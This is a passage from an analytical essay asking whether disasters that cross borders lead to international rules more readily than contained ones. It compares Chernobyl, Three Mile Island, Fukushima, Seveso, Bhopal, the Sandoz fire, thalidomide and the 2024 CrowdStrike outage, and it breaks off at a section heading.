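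A contained accident therefore led to international rules, which refutes the claim that contained harm brings only national law. It even led some states to ask for a treaty, though they didn't get one until after Chernobyl. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records that the American delegate to that year's negotiations recalled an American proposal from 1981 and said that other countries had not been ready for such conventions until the previous few months. The remark also made the United States look far-sighted, but the sequence of events supports it.

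The 1985 guidelines also suggest that governments were thinking about spillover well before Chernobyl. They apply only to releases that might cross a border, and the experts behind them worried particularly about accidents near countries with no nuclear plants, because those countries would be poorly equipped to cope. In 1979, Austria had called for more attention to cross-border effects. This fits the economic argument that a contained disaster can lead to international rules by convincing governments that the next one may not be contained.

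### Chernobyl and the two conventions

Early on 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl were testing how long the plant would keep producing electricity after a power cut. They had switched off the emergency cooling and disabled several automatic protections. Two explosions blew the roof off the building, and the reactor had no containment structure to hold in the radioactive material.

Other countries first learned of the Chernobyl accident from their own instruments. Malone recounts in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1987) that a worker at a Swedish nuclear plant set off a radiation alarm. The Swedes suspected their own plant until they found high readings all over the country. The wind carried the fallout over Scandinavia and then, by 5 May, into central Europe. The European Community banned fresh food from Eastern Europe, which cost Poland about a million dollars in May alone, and farmers in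 Western Europe lost millions from produce they couldn't sell.

Many victims wanted compensation. Oregon announced that it would bill the Soviet Union $73,000 for radiation tests, and an Italian farmer sued for $730. Britain considered a claim but hesitated, because Scandinavian countries might then have claimed damages from Britain for acid rain. Malone argues that the Soviet Union was clearly responsible under international law but that enforcement was virtually impossible. The conventions gave the victims' governments a promise of warnings and a framework for assistance, but negotiators left out compensation for fallout, which Austria and Luxembourg regretted.

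States made these limited promises quickly. The IAEA's board ordered negotiations on 21 May, experts from 62 countries met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August, and states adopted both conventions on 26 September. The Convention on Early Notification took effect on 27 October, and the Convention on Assistance followed in February 1987. Quick entry into force was easier because each convention needed the consent of only three states, a number that Argentina's delegate found worryingly small.

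### A border in the first article

Under the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), a state must warn others about an accident only if the accident has caused or may cause "an international transboundary release that could be of radiological safety significance for another State". For any other nuclear accident, warning is optional. A repeat of Three Mile Island would probably not require a warning, because so little radiation escaped. It might, though, because the duty also covers releases that may still happen, and American officials spent several days in 1979 worrying about a larger release.

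Negotiators considered a wider trigger and rejected it. Austria, Italy and Switzerland wanted the duty to apply also when a release had led a government to take emergency measures to protect its own people. Three Mile Island would almost certainly have met that test, because the governor of Pennsylvania advised pregnant women and small children living near the plant to leave. Switzerland argued that neighbouring countries needed to hear at that stage to prepare in time. Opponents replied that the board had asked for an agreement about accidents that could have effects across borders. The Dutch delegate accepted the narrower text, believing that it implicitly covered any accident serious enough to need a large emergency response outside the plant.

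The agreement governments reached just after Chernobyl is good evidence for the spillover view. They promised to warn each other about harm that might cross a border, but even after seeing the damage a reactor could do, they would not promise to report harm confined to their own territory.

The conventions' treatment of nuclear weapons fits that view less well, because even here the risk of harm crossing a border wasn't enough to create a duty when a powerful state objected. Most delegations wanted the duty to warn other countries to cover accidents with nuclear weapons, since their fallout can also cross borders. The United States had instructions to oppose this on national security grounds, and warnings of such accidents were made optional. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China said they would give them voluntarily.

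Under the Convention on Assistance, a country can ask for help with a nuclear accident wherever it began, even if no radiation leaves its own territory. States had reason to agree to this even without spillover, since each of them might one day need foreign specialists or equipment. Agreeing also committed them to little, because every state can refuse a request.

### How much of the text already existed

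The notification convention resembles the 1985 guidelines closely, though it leaves out some of their most demanding parts.

| | Guidelines of 1985 | Convention of 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| **When to warn** | A release might cross or has crossed a border and could matter for safety | Almost the same |
| **Practical threshold** | The plant's emergency plan alerts outside authorities, and its emergency zone reaches over the border | None |
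| **Whom to warn** | Neighbouring states | Any state that may be affected |
| **What to report** | Seven kinds of information | All seven, plus the location, the suspected cause and how the release will probably develop |
| **Contact points** | Available 24 hours a day | The same |
| **Joint planning and exercises** | A full chapter | Left to separate agreements |
| **Legal force** | A recommendation | Binding on members |

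Both texts contain the odd phrase "radiological safety significance", which neither defines. Switzerland, Portugal and Canada complained about it in 1986, but it stayed in. The phrase is stronger evidence of borrowing than the overlap in the facts the two texts list, since any sensible list of facts about a nuclear accident could look much the same. Austria's delegate described the negotiators' work as turning the guidelines into conventions.

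The assistance convention follows the 1984 guidelines in much the same way. Both cover who directs the foreign helpers, who pays them, what immunities they have and how to settle disputes. Under both, the country that asks for help has overall charge of it within its territory and must normally shield the helpers from lawsuits. Argentina's delegate thought this unfair to a country already facing a disaster.

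The guidelines might not have helped Sweden even if the Soviet Union had followed them, because they recommended agreements between neighbours and Sweden had no land border with the Soviet Union. The convention isn't limited to neighbours, which is probably the clearest effect of Chernobyl on its text. Soviet representatives had taken part in the meetings that produced both sets of guidelines, so ignorance of what other countries expected can't explain the Soviet silence in April 1986.

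The binding convention left out some of the detail in the guidelines. Argentina complained that it omitted their practical thresholds and their chapter on joint planning. Iran tried to add a mention of advance planning for emergencies, but the United States objected. A state that followed the guidelines in full would have done more for its neighbours than one that did only what the convention required.

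### The slower results

The conventions of 1986 deal with what happens after an accident. States did not adopt a treaty on preventing accidents, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, until June 1994, and it took effect in October 1996. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA explain that, until Chernobyl, governments had mostly treated the safety of a power plant as a national matter, partly because a plant, unlike a ship or an aircraft, stays in one country.

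Members of the Convention on Nuclear Safety must have laws and a regulator for their civil nuclear power plants, and must assess how safe the plants are. Every three years they report on what they have done, and the other members review the reports. There is no penalty for a poor report. By 2005 every country with a working nuclear power plant had joined. The duties apply whether or not any radiation escapes, so this treaty reaches much further into domestic affairs than the notification convention does.

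Chernobyl's fallout helps explain why states accepted this, since it had shown them that another country's badly run plant could endanger their own people. But by 1994 the Soviet Union had also collapsed, and Western governments were worried about the Soviet-designed reactors still running in Eastern Europe. A longer gap between a disaster and a treaty makes it harder to say that one caused the other.

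In 1989, companies and state agencies that ran reactors on both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow. Its members inspect each other's plants, much as members of the American Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had been doing since Three Mile Island. American companies developed this method after an accident whose harm stayed within the country, and it spread around the world after Chernobyl, whose fallout crossed borders.

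### What else could explain the difference

Fallout abroad was only one of several differences between the accidents.

| | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl |
|---|---|---|
| **Damage abroad** | None | Contaminated food and lost sales across Europe |
| **Damage at home** | No detectable health effects from radiation | 28 dead by the end of July, and mass evacuation |
| **When other countries knew** | The same day | Two days later, from their own instruments |
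| **Texts ready to use** | None | Two sets of guidelines |
| **International result** | Guidelines, safety reviews and incident reporting | Two conventions within five months, and a third in 1994 |

The two sets of guidelines prepared beforehand can explain why the negotiations in Vienna took only four weeks, but not why governments began them. Both had been available since January 1985, and no treaty came of them in the fifteen months before Chernobyl.

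Soviet secrecy explains the convention on notification better than the one on assistance. Other countries had received no warning, so a duty to warn was an obvious remedy, but it's less clear why anger about the delay would lead to a treaty on assistance. Secrecy is also hard to separate from spillover as an explanation. The silence did harm abroad because fallout was heading there and people needed to know what was safe to eat.

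Scale is much harder to rule out as an explanation. The ideal comparison would be a disaster as bad as Chernobyl whose fallout stayed in one country. The closest case is probably the explosion of a nuclear waste tank in the Urals in 1957, which contaminated a large area of the Soviet Union and forced thousands of people to leave. No treaty followed, but the Soviet government kept the accident secret for three decades, so other governments had little chance to respond.

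Governments may also have been trying to save nuclear power. Italy's delegate said in Vienna that nuclear energy would be difficult to develop without public support and that the world's public expected a meaningful agreement. Several other delegates made similar points. Three Mile Island had also damaged public confidence, so this motive can't by itself explain why only one of the accidents led to treaties. But Chernobyl frightened far more people, and television pictures of the ruined reactor might have frightened them just as much if the fallout had stayed in Ukraine.

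Two accidents are too few to tell all these explanations apart. The negotiating record shows that governments made the duty to warn depend on radiation crossing a border, but it doesn't show what they would have done about an equally deadly accident that hurt only Soviet citizens.

### Fukushima

The Fukushima Daiichi accident in Japan provides a partial test. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the plant, and three reactors melted down. Fukushima and Chernobyl are the only accidents with the highest rating on the international scale of nuclear events. Within about two weeks, monitoring stations in North America and Europe had detected radioactive material from the plant at levels far too low to be dangerous.

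After the Fukushima accident, Japan replaced its nuclear regulator, and the IAEA's members endorsed a non-binding action plan. Switzerland then proposed an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety. It would have required new plants to be designed so that even a serious accident would not cause long-term contamination outside the site, and required owners to upgrade existing plants towards the same goal. The treaty's members agreed to hold a conference on the amendment, but the United States and Russia were among those that opposed the amendment itself. In February 2015 the conference adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead. The declaration has similar aims but is not legally binding, and it calls only for reasonably practicable improvements to existing plants.

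Fukushima was largely a contained disaster if spillover means material damage abroad, as it should in a fair test of the economic model. It then resembles Three Mile Island, since both led to major changes at home and soft law abroad. If spillover instead includes any measurable radiation that crosses a border, Fukushima shows that spillover doesn't guarantee a treaty. Its outcome is also some evidence against the idea that scale alone produces treaties, since it was the worst nuclear accident in 25 years.

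That evidence is limited, because by 2011 states already had conventions on notification, assistance and safety, which left less for a new treaty to cover. The Swiss proposal would also have required far more of states than the 1986 agreements did. A government can warn its neighbours at almost no cost, but rebuilding old reactors would have been expensive for some of the countries at the conference.

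## Seveso and Bhopal: contained disasters that led to international rules

Two chemical disasters that did no direct damage abroad led to binding international rules, while Three Mile Island and Fukushima, which did little material damage abroad, led only to non-binding ones. After a plant released dioxin over Seveso in Italy in 1976, the European Community, the forerunner of the EU, passed a law on dangerous industrial plants that applied in all its member states. After a gas leak killed thousands of people at Bhopal in India in 1984, several international bodies adopted rules, including a global treaty that few states have joined.

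### Seveso and its directive

The plant stood about 20 kilometres north of Milan and made trichlorophenol, an ingredient of a disinfectant. On 10 July 1976, a reactor overheated hours after workers had shut it down for the weekend. A safety valve opened and released a cloud containing dioxin, one of the most poisonous substances known. Estimates of the amount of dioxin in ARIA, a French database of industrial accidents, range from 200 grams to 40 kilograms. The European food-safety review *Risk for animal and human health related to the presence of dioxins* gives up to 30 kilograms.

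The cloud affected about 37,000 residents, according to *A comparative assessment of major international disasters* (Lucchini, Hashim and colleagues, 2017). About 200 children developed chloracne, a skin disease, and later studies found higher rates of some cancers. The authorities took 15 days to begin evacuating the most contaminated zone, where 736 people lived. Some 81,000 animals died or had to be slaughtered. The harm was contained within northern Italy, but the plant belonged to a subsidiary of Givaudan, a Swiss company that was part of the Swiss drug maker Hoffmann-La Roche.

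The European Commission proposed a law in July 1979 and national ministers adopted it in June 1982, according to EU Monitor's *Major accident hazards of certain industrial activities* (1979). IEEP's *Major accident hazards* (2022), a manual of European environmental policy, credits Seveso with prompting the law. Seveso was probably not the only cause, since an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, had killed 28 people in 1974. Flixborough was also a contained disaster, so its influence on the law would not support the spillover view either.

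The law was a directive, which obliges each member state to achieve a result through its own legislation. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive of 24 June 1982 on the major-accident hazards* (1982) required companies to take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents and to be able to prove at any time that they had identified the dangers. Companies with large quantities of listed substances also had to tell the authorities what they held, how an accident could happen and how many people on the site it would endanger. The authorities had to organise inspections and make sure there was an emergency plan for the surrounding area. Residents near the Seveso plant hadn't known what it made, and the directive required that people living near such sites be told how to behave in an accident.

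Unlike the duty to warn in the 1986 nuclear convention, these duties applied whether or not an accident could affect another country. The directive covered serious danger to people "inside or outside the establishment", whichever country they were in. Governments also had to give neighbouring member states the safety information they gave their own residents, but this requirement takes up one paragraph of the directive's 21 articles.

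Governments also had to report major accidents to the Commission, which kept a register of the accidents' causes and lessons for all member states to use. The common-mode view predicts this kind of information sharing, but mostly through voluntary arrangements, and this one was compulsory.

The directive's preamble gives another reason for acting together: different national safety rules could distort competition. If Italy alone had required expensive precautions, Italian chemical companies would have had higher costs than French or German rivals selling in the same market. It's hard to know how much this worried anyone, because the drafters would have had to mention the market in any case. The Community's founding treaty gave it no explicit power over the environment at the time, so the directive relied partly on an article about laws that affect the common market.

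Seveso II, which replaced the earlier directive in 1996, required every site it covered to have a written policy for preventing major accidents (European Parliament, *Control of major-accident hazards involving dangerous substances*, 1996). It also made governments consider accident risks when deciding what could be built near dangerous plants. Ministers had asked for this in 1989, citing Bhopal and a 1984 gas explosion in Mexico City that killed about 500 people, although neither accident had hurt anyone in Europe. The current version, Seveso III, dates from 2012. A European report summarised by Parltrack, a site that follows EU legislation, describes Seveso II as a model for laws in many countries. The EU was judging its own work, but India's 1989 rules on hazardous chemicals closely resemble the directive.

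### The missing drums

Workers packed the last dioxin waste from the plant into 41 drums, which left Italy in the late summer of 1982. According to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Obligations arising from cross border transfers*, they were bound for an incinerator in Basel. A notary certified in December that the contractor had disposed of them properly. In February 1983 a Swiss television programme traced the drums to northern France but no further, and in May they turned up in a disused slaughterhouse.

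The drums aren't known to have hurt anyone in France, but a hazard had crossed the border, and that was enough to cause an uproar. Within two months France had new rules on importing toxic waste. *EC nations may try to halt dumping of toxic waste*, in The Christian Science Monitor, quotes a Commission official as saying that the affair had "lent a sense of urgency" to the problem of waste shipments.

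Harjula (2006), in *Hazardous Waste*, calls the Seveso drums the starting point for international controls on waste shipments within the OECD. The OECD adopted five binding acts on these shipments between 1983 and 1992. Harjula says this work laid the foundation for European laws and for the Basel Convention of 1989, a global treaty on hazardous waste.

Judging by the chronology, the scandal played a smaller part in prompting the rules. Legrand (1984), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission de contrôle des services publics*, the report of a French Senate inquiry, notes that the European Commission had presented its proposal on waste shipments on 17 January 1983, before the public knew that the drums were missing. Two to three million tonnes of hazardous waste were already moving between member states each year, and national controls stopped at the border. Some companies sent their waste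 abroad to escape strict rules at home.

The affair may have helped to strengthen the proposal. In June 1983 environmentalists complained that it gave a country no right to refuse waste, but the draft Legrand described a year later gave the receiving country a month to object. West Germany was still blocking that draft because it had spent heavily on treatment plants and wanted to stop German waste from going elsewhere and foreign waste from filling up its most advanced sites. Ministers adopted the *Council Directive of 6 December 1984 on the supervision and control* of waste shipments (Council of the European Communities, 1984). Other scandals, such as the dumping of Italian toxic waste at Koko in Nigeria, preceded the Basel Convention, so that treaty owes only part of its existence to Seveso.

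The waste rules fit the spillover view well because they deal with danger that one country sends to another. The plant safety directive, which was the response to the accident itself, does not.

### Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas used to make pesticides, leaked from a storage tank at a plant in Bhopal. The plant belonged to Union Carbide India Limited, in which the American company Union Carbide held just over half the shares. More than 500,000 people breathed the gas.

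Nobody knows how many people died at Bhopal. The official count of immediate deaths was 2,259, and the state government later confirmed 3,787. Lucchini and colleagues report estimates of up to 10,000 deaths in the first few days and 15,000 to 20,000 premature deaths over the next two decades. The range is wide partly because nobody measured people's exposure at the time and many survivors fled the city. An official study then had 20 research assistants to follow more than 95,000 people, and by 2010 researchers had lost track of 79% of them.

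In 1985 India passed a law that let the government sue on behalf of all the victims. The government sued Union Carbide in New York, but the judge sent the case to India, where the company settled for $470 million in 1989. India also passed a general environmental protection act in 1986. That same year, the US Congress required local emergency planning around chemical plants and created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of the toxic substances that companies release.

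The international response was slower and mostly weaker. In 1988 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) started a voluntary programme, Awareness and Preparedness for Emergencies at Local Level (APELL), which helps companies, local officials and residents plan for accidents together. The OECD adopted two acts in the same year. One obliged member countries to exchange information about plants where an accident could cause damage across a border. The other obliged them to make sure people living near any hazardous plant knew what to do in an emergency. A major chemical spill had polluted the Rhine by then, so Bhopal was not the only reason for either act, and the first act fits the spill better than it fits Bhopal.

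The one global treaty came from the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency in which unions and employers vote alongside governments. The ILO's *Convention (No.174) concerning the Prevention of Major Industrial Accidents* (1993) sets out duties for employers and rights for workers, including the right to interrupt dangerous work if they have good reason to think a major accident is imminent. It also requires an exporting country that bans a substance or process because it could cause a major accident to make the ban and the reasons for it known to importing countries. The convention's preamble mentions a 1990 treaty on chemicals and a 1991 code of practice, so Bhopal was at most the start of a long process.

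By June 2026, 19 countries, about a tenth of the ILO's members, had ratified the *Convention concerning the prevention of major industrial accidents*, according to Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. India joined in 2008, 24 years after the Bhopal disaster, and Switzerland in 2022. Italy and the United States have never joined.

The low number of ratifications is arguably what the spillover view predicts after a contained disaster. Delegates at an ILO conference can adopt a convention without binding their own countries, so ratification is the better measure of what governments want. But low participation is common among the ILO's technical conventions, and many countries that stayed out, including Italy, have strict laws of their own.

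A high death toll alone doesn't produce treaties quickly. Bhopal killed at least eighty times as many people as Chernobyl had by the time of the 1986 negotiations, yet the treaty that followed Bhopal took over eight years. But this comparison can't show whether Chernobyl led to treaties faster because its harm crossed borders or because it reached powerful countries. The people Bhopal harmed were mostly poor residents of a developing country, while Chernobyl's fallout landed on some of the richest states in Europe.

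### How contained disasters affected rules abroad

The common market was the most effective channel because it led to law that bound every member state. It worked because the Community already had institutions that could pass such a law. India and the United States also traded, but no body could legislate for both. In this respect, Seveso supports the view that existing institutions decide the outcome.

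Multinational ownership had more influence on who paid than on the rules. The directive that followed the accident at the Swiss-owned plant near Seveso did not bind Switzerland, because Switzerland was not a member of the Community. Hoffmann-La Roche took charge of the drums after they were found and had the waste in them burned in Switzerland, and its subsidiaries compensated residents. The Bhopal victims did not get a trial in the United States, although the company they blamed was American.

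Union Carbide made methyl isocyanate at Institute, West Virginia, as well as at Bhopal, so Americans asked whether the same disaster could happen at Institute. In August 1985 the Institute plant leaked a different toxic chemical, and more than 100 people went to hospital. Harjula credits the 1986 inventory to Bhopal and to a similar accident soon after it. The inventory could be explained as a response to the domestic accident alone, as the national-law hypothesis predicts, but the Institute leak killed nobody and would probably have attracted much less attention if Bhopal had not come first.

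Other countries then copied the American inventory, much as Simmons describes for financial rules. The OECD began promoting similar registers in the 1990s, and in 2003 European and other states adopted a treaty that requires them. Bhopal therefore contributed to a second treaty through another country's domestic law. The registers mainly record routine pollution, though, so they would do little to prevent another Bhopal.

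Labour organisations were the last channel through which these disasters led to international rules. Chemical workers in Brazil and India face much the same dangers, and unions could ask for common standards at the International Labour Organization (ILO). This resembles the argument about a shared product, except that the countries share a kind of workplace. Unions could vote on the text of an ILO convention but could not make governments ratify it.

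### The Sandoz fire, and how strong the rules were

On 1 November 1986, six months after Chernobyl, a warehouse owned by the Swiss chemical company Sandoz caught fire near Basel. Water from the fire hoses washed pesticides into the Rhine and turned it red. EECentre, a training centre for environmental emergencies, describes a toxic plume 70 kilometres long that flowed through France and Germany to the Netherlands and killed hundreds of thousands of fish. The Rhine's alarm system was activated almost a day late, according to UN Today, a magazine for UN staff.

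The Sandoz accident clearly caused harm across borders, and a treaty on such accidents followed. Members of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which also include the United States and Canada, adopted the *Convention on the Transboundary Effects of Industrial Accidents* (1992). It requires a state to identify plants where an accident could affect another country, tell that country about them and warn it when something goes wrong. A plant like the one at Bhopal, hundreds of kilometres from any border, would normally fall outside the convention.

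| | Seveso directive | ILO convention | UNECE convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main disaster behind it** | Seveso, 1976 | Bhopal, 1984 | Sandoz, 1986 |
| **Damage abroad** | None | None | Pollution in three countries downstream |
| **Adopted** | 1982 | 1993 | 1992 |
| **Took effect** | 1984 | 1997 | 2000 |
| **Who has joined** | Every member state | 19 states | 42 states and the EU |
| **Plants covered** | Those with listed dangerous substances | Major-hazard sites | Those that could harm another country |
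| **Enforcement** | European Court of Justice | ILO reviews and complaints | Mostly negotiation |

Cross-border damage didn't make the response much faster. Governments took about five and a half years to agree on a text after the Sandoz fire, and just under six after Seveso. The UNECE convention that followed Sandoz then needed 16 ratifications, which took eight years, so it took effect more than 13 years after the fire.

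The UNECE treaty on cross-border industrial accidents has far more members than the ILO convention on industrial accidents in general, but the totals aren't directly comparable because the UNECE treaty is regional and the ILO convention is open to almost every country. A fairer comparison counts only states in the UNECE region, where 42 joined the UNECE treaty and 13 ratified the ILO convention. This is some evidence that governments are more willing to make commitments to each other about harm that crosses borders, even though the contained disaster at Bhopal was much worse than the cross-border Sandoz accident, which killed no one.

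The European directive is nevertheless the strongest of the three, because the Commission can take a government that ignores it to the European Court of Justice. According to Verdragenbank's *Convention on the Transboundary Effect of Industrial Accidents* page, only six members of the UNECE convention have declared that they accept compulsory arbitration or the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in disputes under it. The United States and Canada signed the convention in 1992 but never ratified it.

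The EU joined the convention with a reservation that its members would apply it among themselves according to EU rules, and told the other parties that the Seveso directives cover the same subject. Of the 42 states in the convention, 25 are EU members. If a chemical plant in one of these 25 endangers people in another, the rules that apply are largely ones Europe adopted because of a disaster inside Italy.

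## Thalidomide and the 2024 CrowdStrike outage: one product failing in many countries

The sedative thalidomide and a software update from the American security company CrowdStrike each caused harm in dozens of countries. They are therefore better tests of whether common-mode harm leads to international rules than Seveso and Bhopal, which were failures at single plants. Thalidomide led to strict national laws, a European directive and a voluntary worldwide system for sharing reports of side effects. The CrowdStrike outage has so far led to very few measures beyond those governments had already planned.

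### A drug with many names

The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in October 1957, marketing it as a sedative safe enough to take without a prescription. Doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. The drug was sold in 46 countries and caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children, according to Vargesson's *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (2015). About 5,000 of them were West German, according to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*. Nobody knows the true total, because many affected babies died before or soon after birth. Wellcome Collection, a London museum and library, gives a figure of 24,600 affected live births.

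Companies sold thalidomide under dozens of names, often mixed with other ingredients as a remedy for colds, asthma or migraine. The Japanese company Dainippon made it by its own process. A victim in Tokyo and one in Hamburg might have been harmed by products that shared only the thalidomide molecule.

Two doctors separately identified thalidomide as the cause of birth defects in 1961. In Sydney, William McBride delivered three babies with similar deformities in five weeks, found that all the mothers had taken thalidomide, and persuaded the hospital to stop using it in June. McBride also told the distributor's Australian staff, who promised to inform the London office. According to *The History of Thalidomide*, that office did not receive the report until 21 November. By then Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, had warned the manufacturer, Grünenthal.

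Another German paediatrician, Weicker, had come close to identifying the cause in August. Five of the 20 case histories Weicker had collected mentioned thalidomide, but someone told Weicker that Americans used the drug widely and had no such births. In fact, the drug was not on sale in the United States. Accurate information from one other country might have exposed the cause three months earlier.

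### Nine months between withdrawals

Thalidomide stayed on sale in some countries long after others had withdrawn it. The dates below come from Hinoshita's *Guide for the Management of Thalidomide Embryopathy* (2020) and, for Canada, from a victims' association's account in *The Canadian Tragedy* (thalidomide.ca).

| Country | Withdrawal |
|---|---|
| West Germany | 27 November 1961 |
| United Kingdom | 2 December 1961 |
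| Sweden | 18 December 1961 |
| Canada | 2 March 1962 |
| Japan | 13 September 1962 |

Thalidomide went on sale in Canada only in April 1961, so more than a quarter of its time on the Canadian market came after its withdrawal in Germany.

In Japan, a news agency reported the German findings on the day of the withdrawal. But it called the drug thalidomide, and Japanese doctors knew it as Isomin or Proban M. Dainippon's president told distributors to keep selling their stocks. The company withdrew the drug only after a Japanese newspaper reported seven cases that a doctor in Hokkaido had found. As with the dying forests in West Germany, evidence of damage at home had more effect than evidence from abroad.

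Hinoshita reports that more than 100 affected children were born in Japan after Lenz's warning. A prompt withdrawal would not have protected all of them. Thalidomide does its damage about three to five weeks after conception, so some of the mothers had already taken it when the warning came.

### Why the United States was largely spared

In 1960, an American company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), thought the evidence of safety inadequate and refused to approve the drug despite constant pressure from the company. She had noticed European reports of nerve damage in long-term users, the first of which a Scottish doctor had published in a British medical journal, and she asked for proof that the drug was safe in pregnancy. The United States therefore avoided approving a drug that caused birth defects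 partly because doctors abroad had reported a different side effect.

The United States did not escape entirely. The company had given doctors more than 2.5 million tablets as part of supposed clinical trials, and about 20,000 patients took them. *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* counts at least 207 pregnant women among them, 17 of whom later reported having deformed infants. Helen Taussig, an American cardiologist who publicised the disaster, was convinced that the American system would normally have let the drug through.

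### The laws of the 1960s

The United States largely avoided the thalidomide disaster but passed one of the strictest laws. Senator Estes Kefauver's drug industry bill was losing momentum in Congress until he revived it in July 1962 by telling the press about thalidomide. The FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* credits the near disaster with helping the bill pass. The resulting 1962 Drug Amendments required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to give the FDA detailed plans before testing it on people. Three Mile Island showed that alarm can cross borders even when damage does not, and in the thalidomide case alarm helped change US law.

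Britain set up a Committee on Safety of Drugs in 1963, which relied on companies' cooperation until the Medicines Act of 1968 made licensing compulsory. Australia also created an expert committee in 1963, which Kennedy's *Thalidomide* (2016) calls a direct consequence of the tragedy. West Germany had the most victims and the world's second-largest drug industry but did not pass a comprehensive law until 1976, so the number of victims is a poor guide to how quickly a country acted.

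By then West Germany also had European obligations. On 26 January 1965 the six members of the European Economic Community adopted *Council Directive 65/65/EEC* (Council of the European Communities, 1965), which barred companies from selling a branded medicine in any member state without that state's authorisation. A government had to refuse authorisation if the medicine was harmful or if the company had not shown that it worked. Each state made its own decision, so a drug that France rejected could still be sold in Italy.

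The directive resembles the later one on dangerous chemical plants in both purpose and form. Its preamble put public health first but also cited differences between national rules as a hindrance to trade. Thalidomide made some kind of drug law likely in every member state, and the common market gave governments a reason to make those laws similar. A revised version, *Directive 2001/83/EC* (European Parliament and Council, 2001), is still in force.

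### A worldwide system that binds nobody

Outside Europe, governments turned to the World Health Organization (WHO). In 1963 its assembly adopted a resolution that "invites" member states to collect information on serious side effects (quoted in Pal, *Medicines Safety in WHO*). The resolution also asked them to tell the WHO immediately when they banned or restricted a drug for safety reasons. Such notice would have helped doctors in Canada and Japan.

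Ten countries that already collected reports of suspected drug side effects began pooling them in 1968. The United States hosted the project, although thalidomide had done little damage there. The WHO made the programme permanent after a three-year trial, according to New Zealand's medicines regulator, Medsafe (2018). A centre in Uppsala, Sweden, has run it since 1978. The programme now has more than 170 full and associate members and covers about 99% of the world's population, according to Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Safety in numbers*.

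Governments could have chosen a stronger response through the WHO assembly, which can adopt binding regulations on the safety of medicines in international trade but has never done so. WHO's *79th World Health Assembly adopts resolution to strengthen pharmacovigilance* (2026) describes the assembly's latest step, another resolution calling on states to improve their monitoring.

This fits the common-mode view that governments need each other's information more than their promises. Another possible explanation is that countries with large drug companies did not want binding rules, which would have led to much the same outcome.

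The national laws later meant that a company selling one drug in Europe, Japan and the United States had to satisfy three sets of testing rules, often by repeating expensive studies. In 1990 regulators and industry associations from all three founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). It writes technical guidelines that take legal effect only when a regulator adopts them. Under one of them, companies test most new drugs for harm to embryos in two species, usually a rodent and the rabbit. Testing one species may not be enough, since mice are much less sensitive to thalidomide than rabbits are. The founders were responding more to the cost of duplicated tests than to thalidomide, though much of that duplication came from laws passed after the disaster.

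### How pooled reports reveal a rare harm

Suppose a drug has 50,000 users in each of 20 countries and gives one user in 10,000 a rare liver disease. Each country then has about five cases. If doctors report only one case in ten, each country receives half a report on average.

McBride became seriously suspicious of thalidomide after three cases. If 20 countries can each expect an average of 0.5 reports, a particular country has a 1.4% chance of receiving three or more, and the chance that at least one of the 20 does is about 25%. If all 20 pool their reports, they can expect ten, and the chance of seeing at least three rises to 99.7%.

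A count alone does not show that the drug is responsible, because people also get liver disease for other reasons. The Uppsala centre therefore compares the number of reports with the number it would expect if the drug and the disease were unrelated:

expected = (reports on the drug × reports of the disease) / all reports.

Suppose a database holds a million reports, of which 2,000 concern the drug and 1,000 concern the disease. Chance alone would produce 2 reports that mention both (2,000 × 1,000 / 1,000,000), so 10 would be five times the expected number.

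Small numbers often produce large ratios by chance, so the centre adds 0.5 to both the reported and expected counts before dividing. Ten reports against an expected two then score 10.5 / 2.5 = 4.2, while one report against an expected 0.2 scores only 1.5 / 0.7, or about 2.1, although both are five times the expected number. One country with one report would have much weaker grounds for suspicion than 20 countries with ten between them. The centre's analysts use the logarithm of this score, allow for chance variation, and then read the individual reports, since a high score is a reason to investigate rather than proof.

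Such a database would probably have done less to uncover thalidomide's effects than this example suggests. The harm was common enough for a single hospital in Sydney to notice, and West Germany had thousands of cases but no effective system for collecting them. The database would have been more useful for spreading the news, particularly because the programme keeps a dictionary that links brand names to their ingredients. A Japanese official could then have looked up Isomin and found the German reports.

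### One faulty file

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent computers running its security program, Falcon, a small file specifying what suspicious behaviour to detect. Falcon runs inside the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, where it can monitor everything else on the machine. If an ordinary program has a serious error, Windows can close it and keep running, but an error in the kernel can crash the whole computer.

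According to Sologic, a company that teaches accident investigation, the fault arose because the new type of instruction had 21 fields but another part of Falcon supplied only 20 values. Earlier files had accepted anything in the last field, so Falcon had never checked it. The July file required that check, so Falcon tried to read a 21st value, accessed memory it should not have, and crashed Windows.

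CrowdStrike's automatic checker missed the problem because it was designed on the assumption that all 21 values would be there. The company had no specific test for this case, and it sent the file to customers everywhere at once instead of trying it on a few first. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million Windows machines had crashed by then. This was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many of the crashed machines belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. Mac and Linux machines were unaffected.

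Many machines crashed again each time they restarted, so a technician had to go to each one and delete the file by hand. Even so, about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines were connected to CrowdStrike again by 29 July, according to its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

The outage was a common-mode harm rather than spillover, even though an American company sent the file abroad. Customers had chosen to install Falcon and receive its updates, and any government could have told its hospitals to use something else. Some of the outage's effects, such as cancelled international flights, did spread from one country to another.

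### What the outage cost

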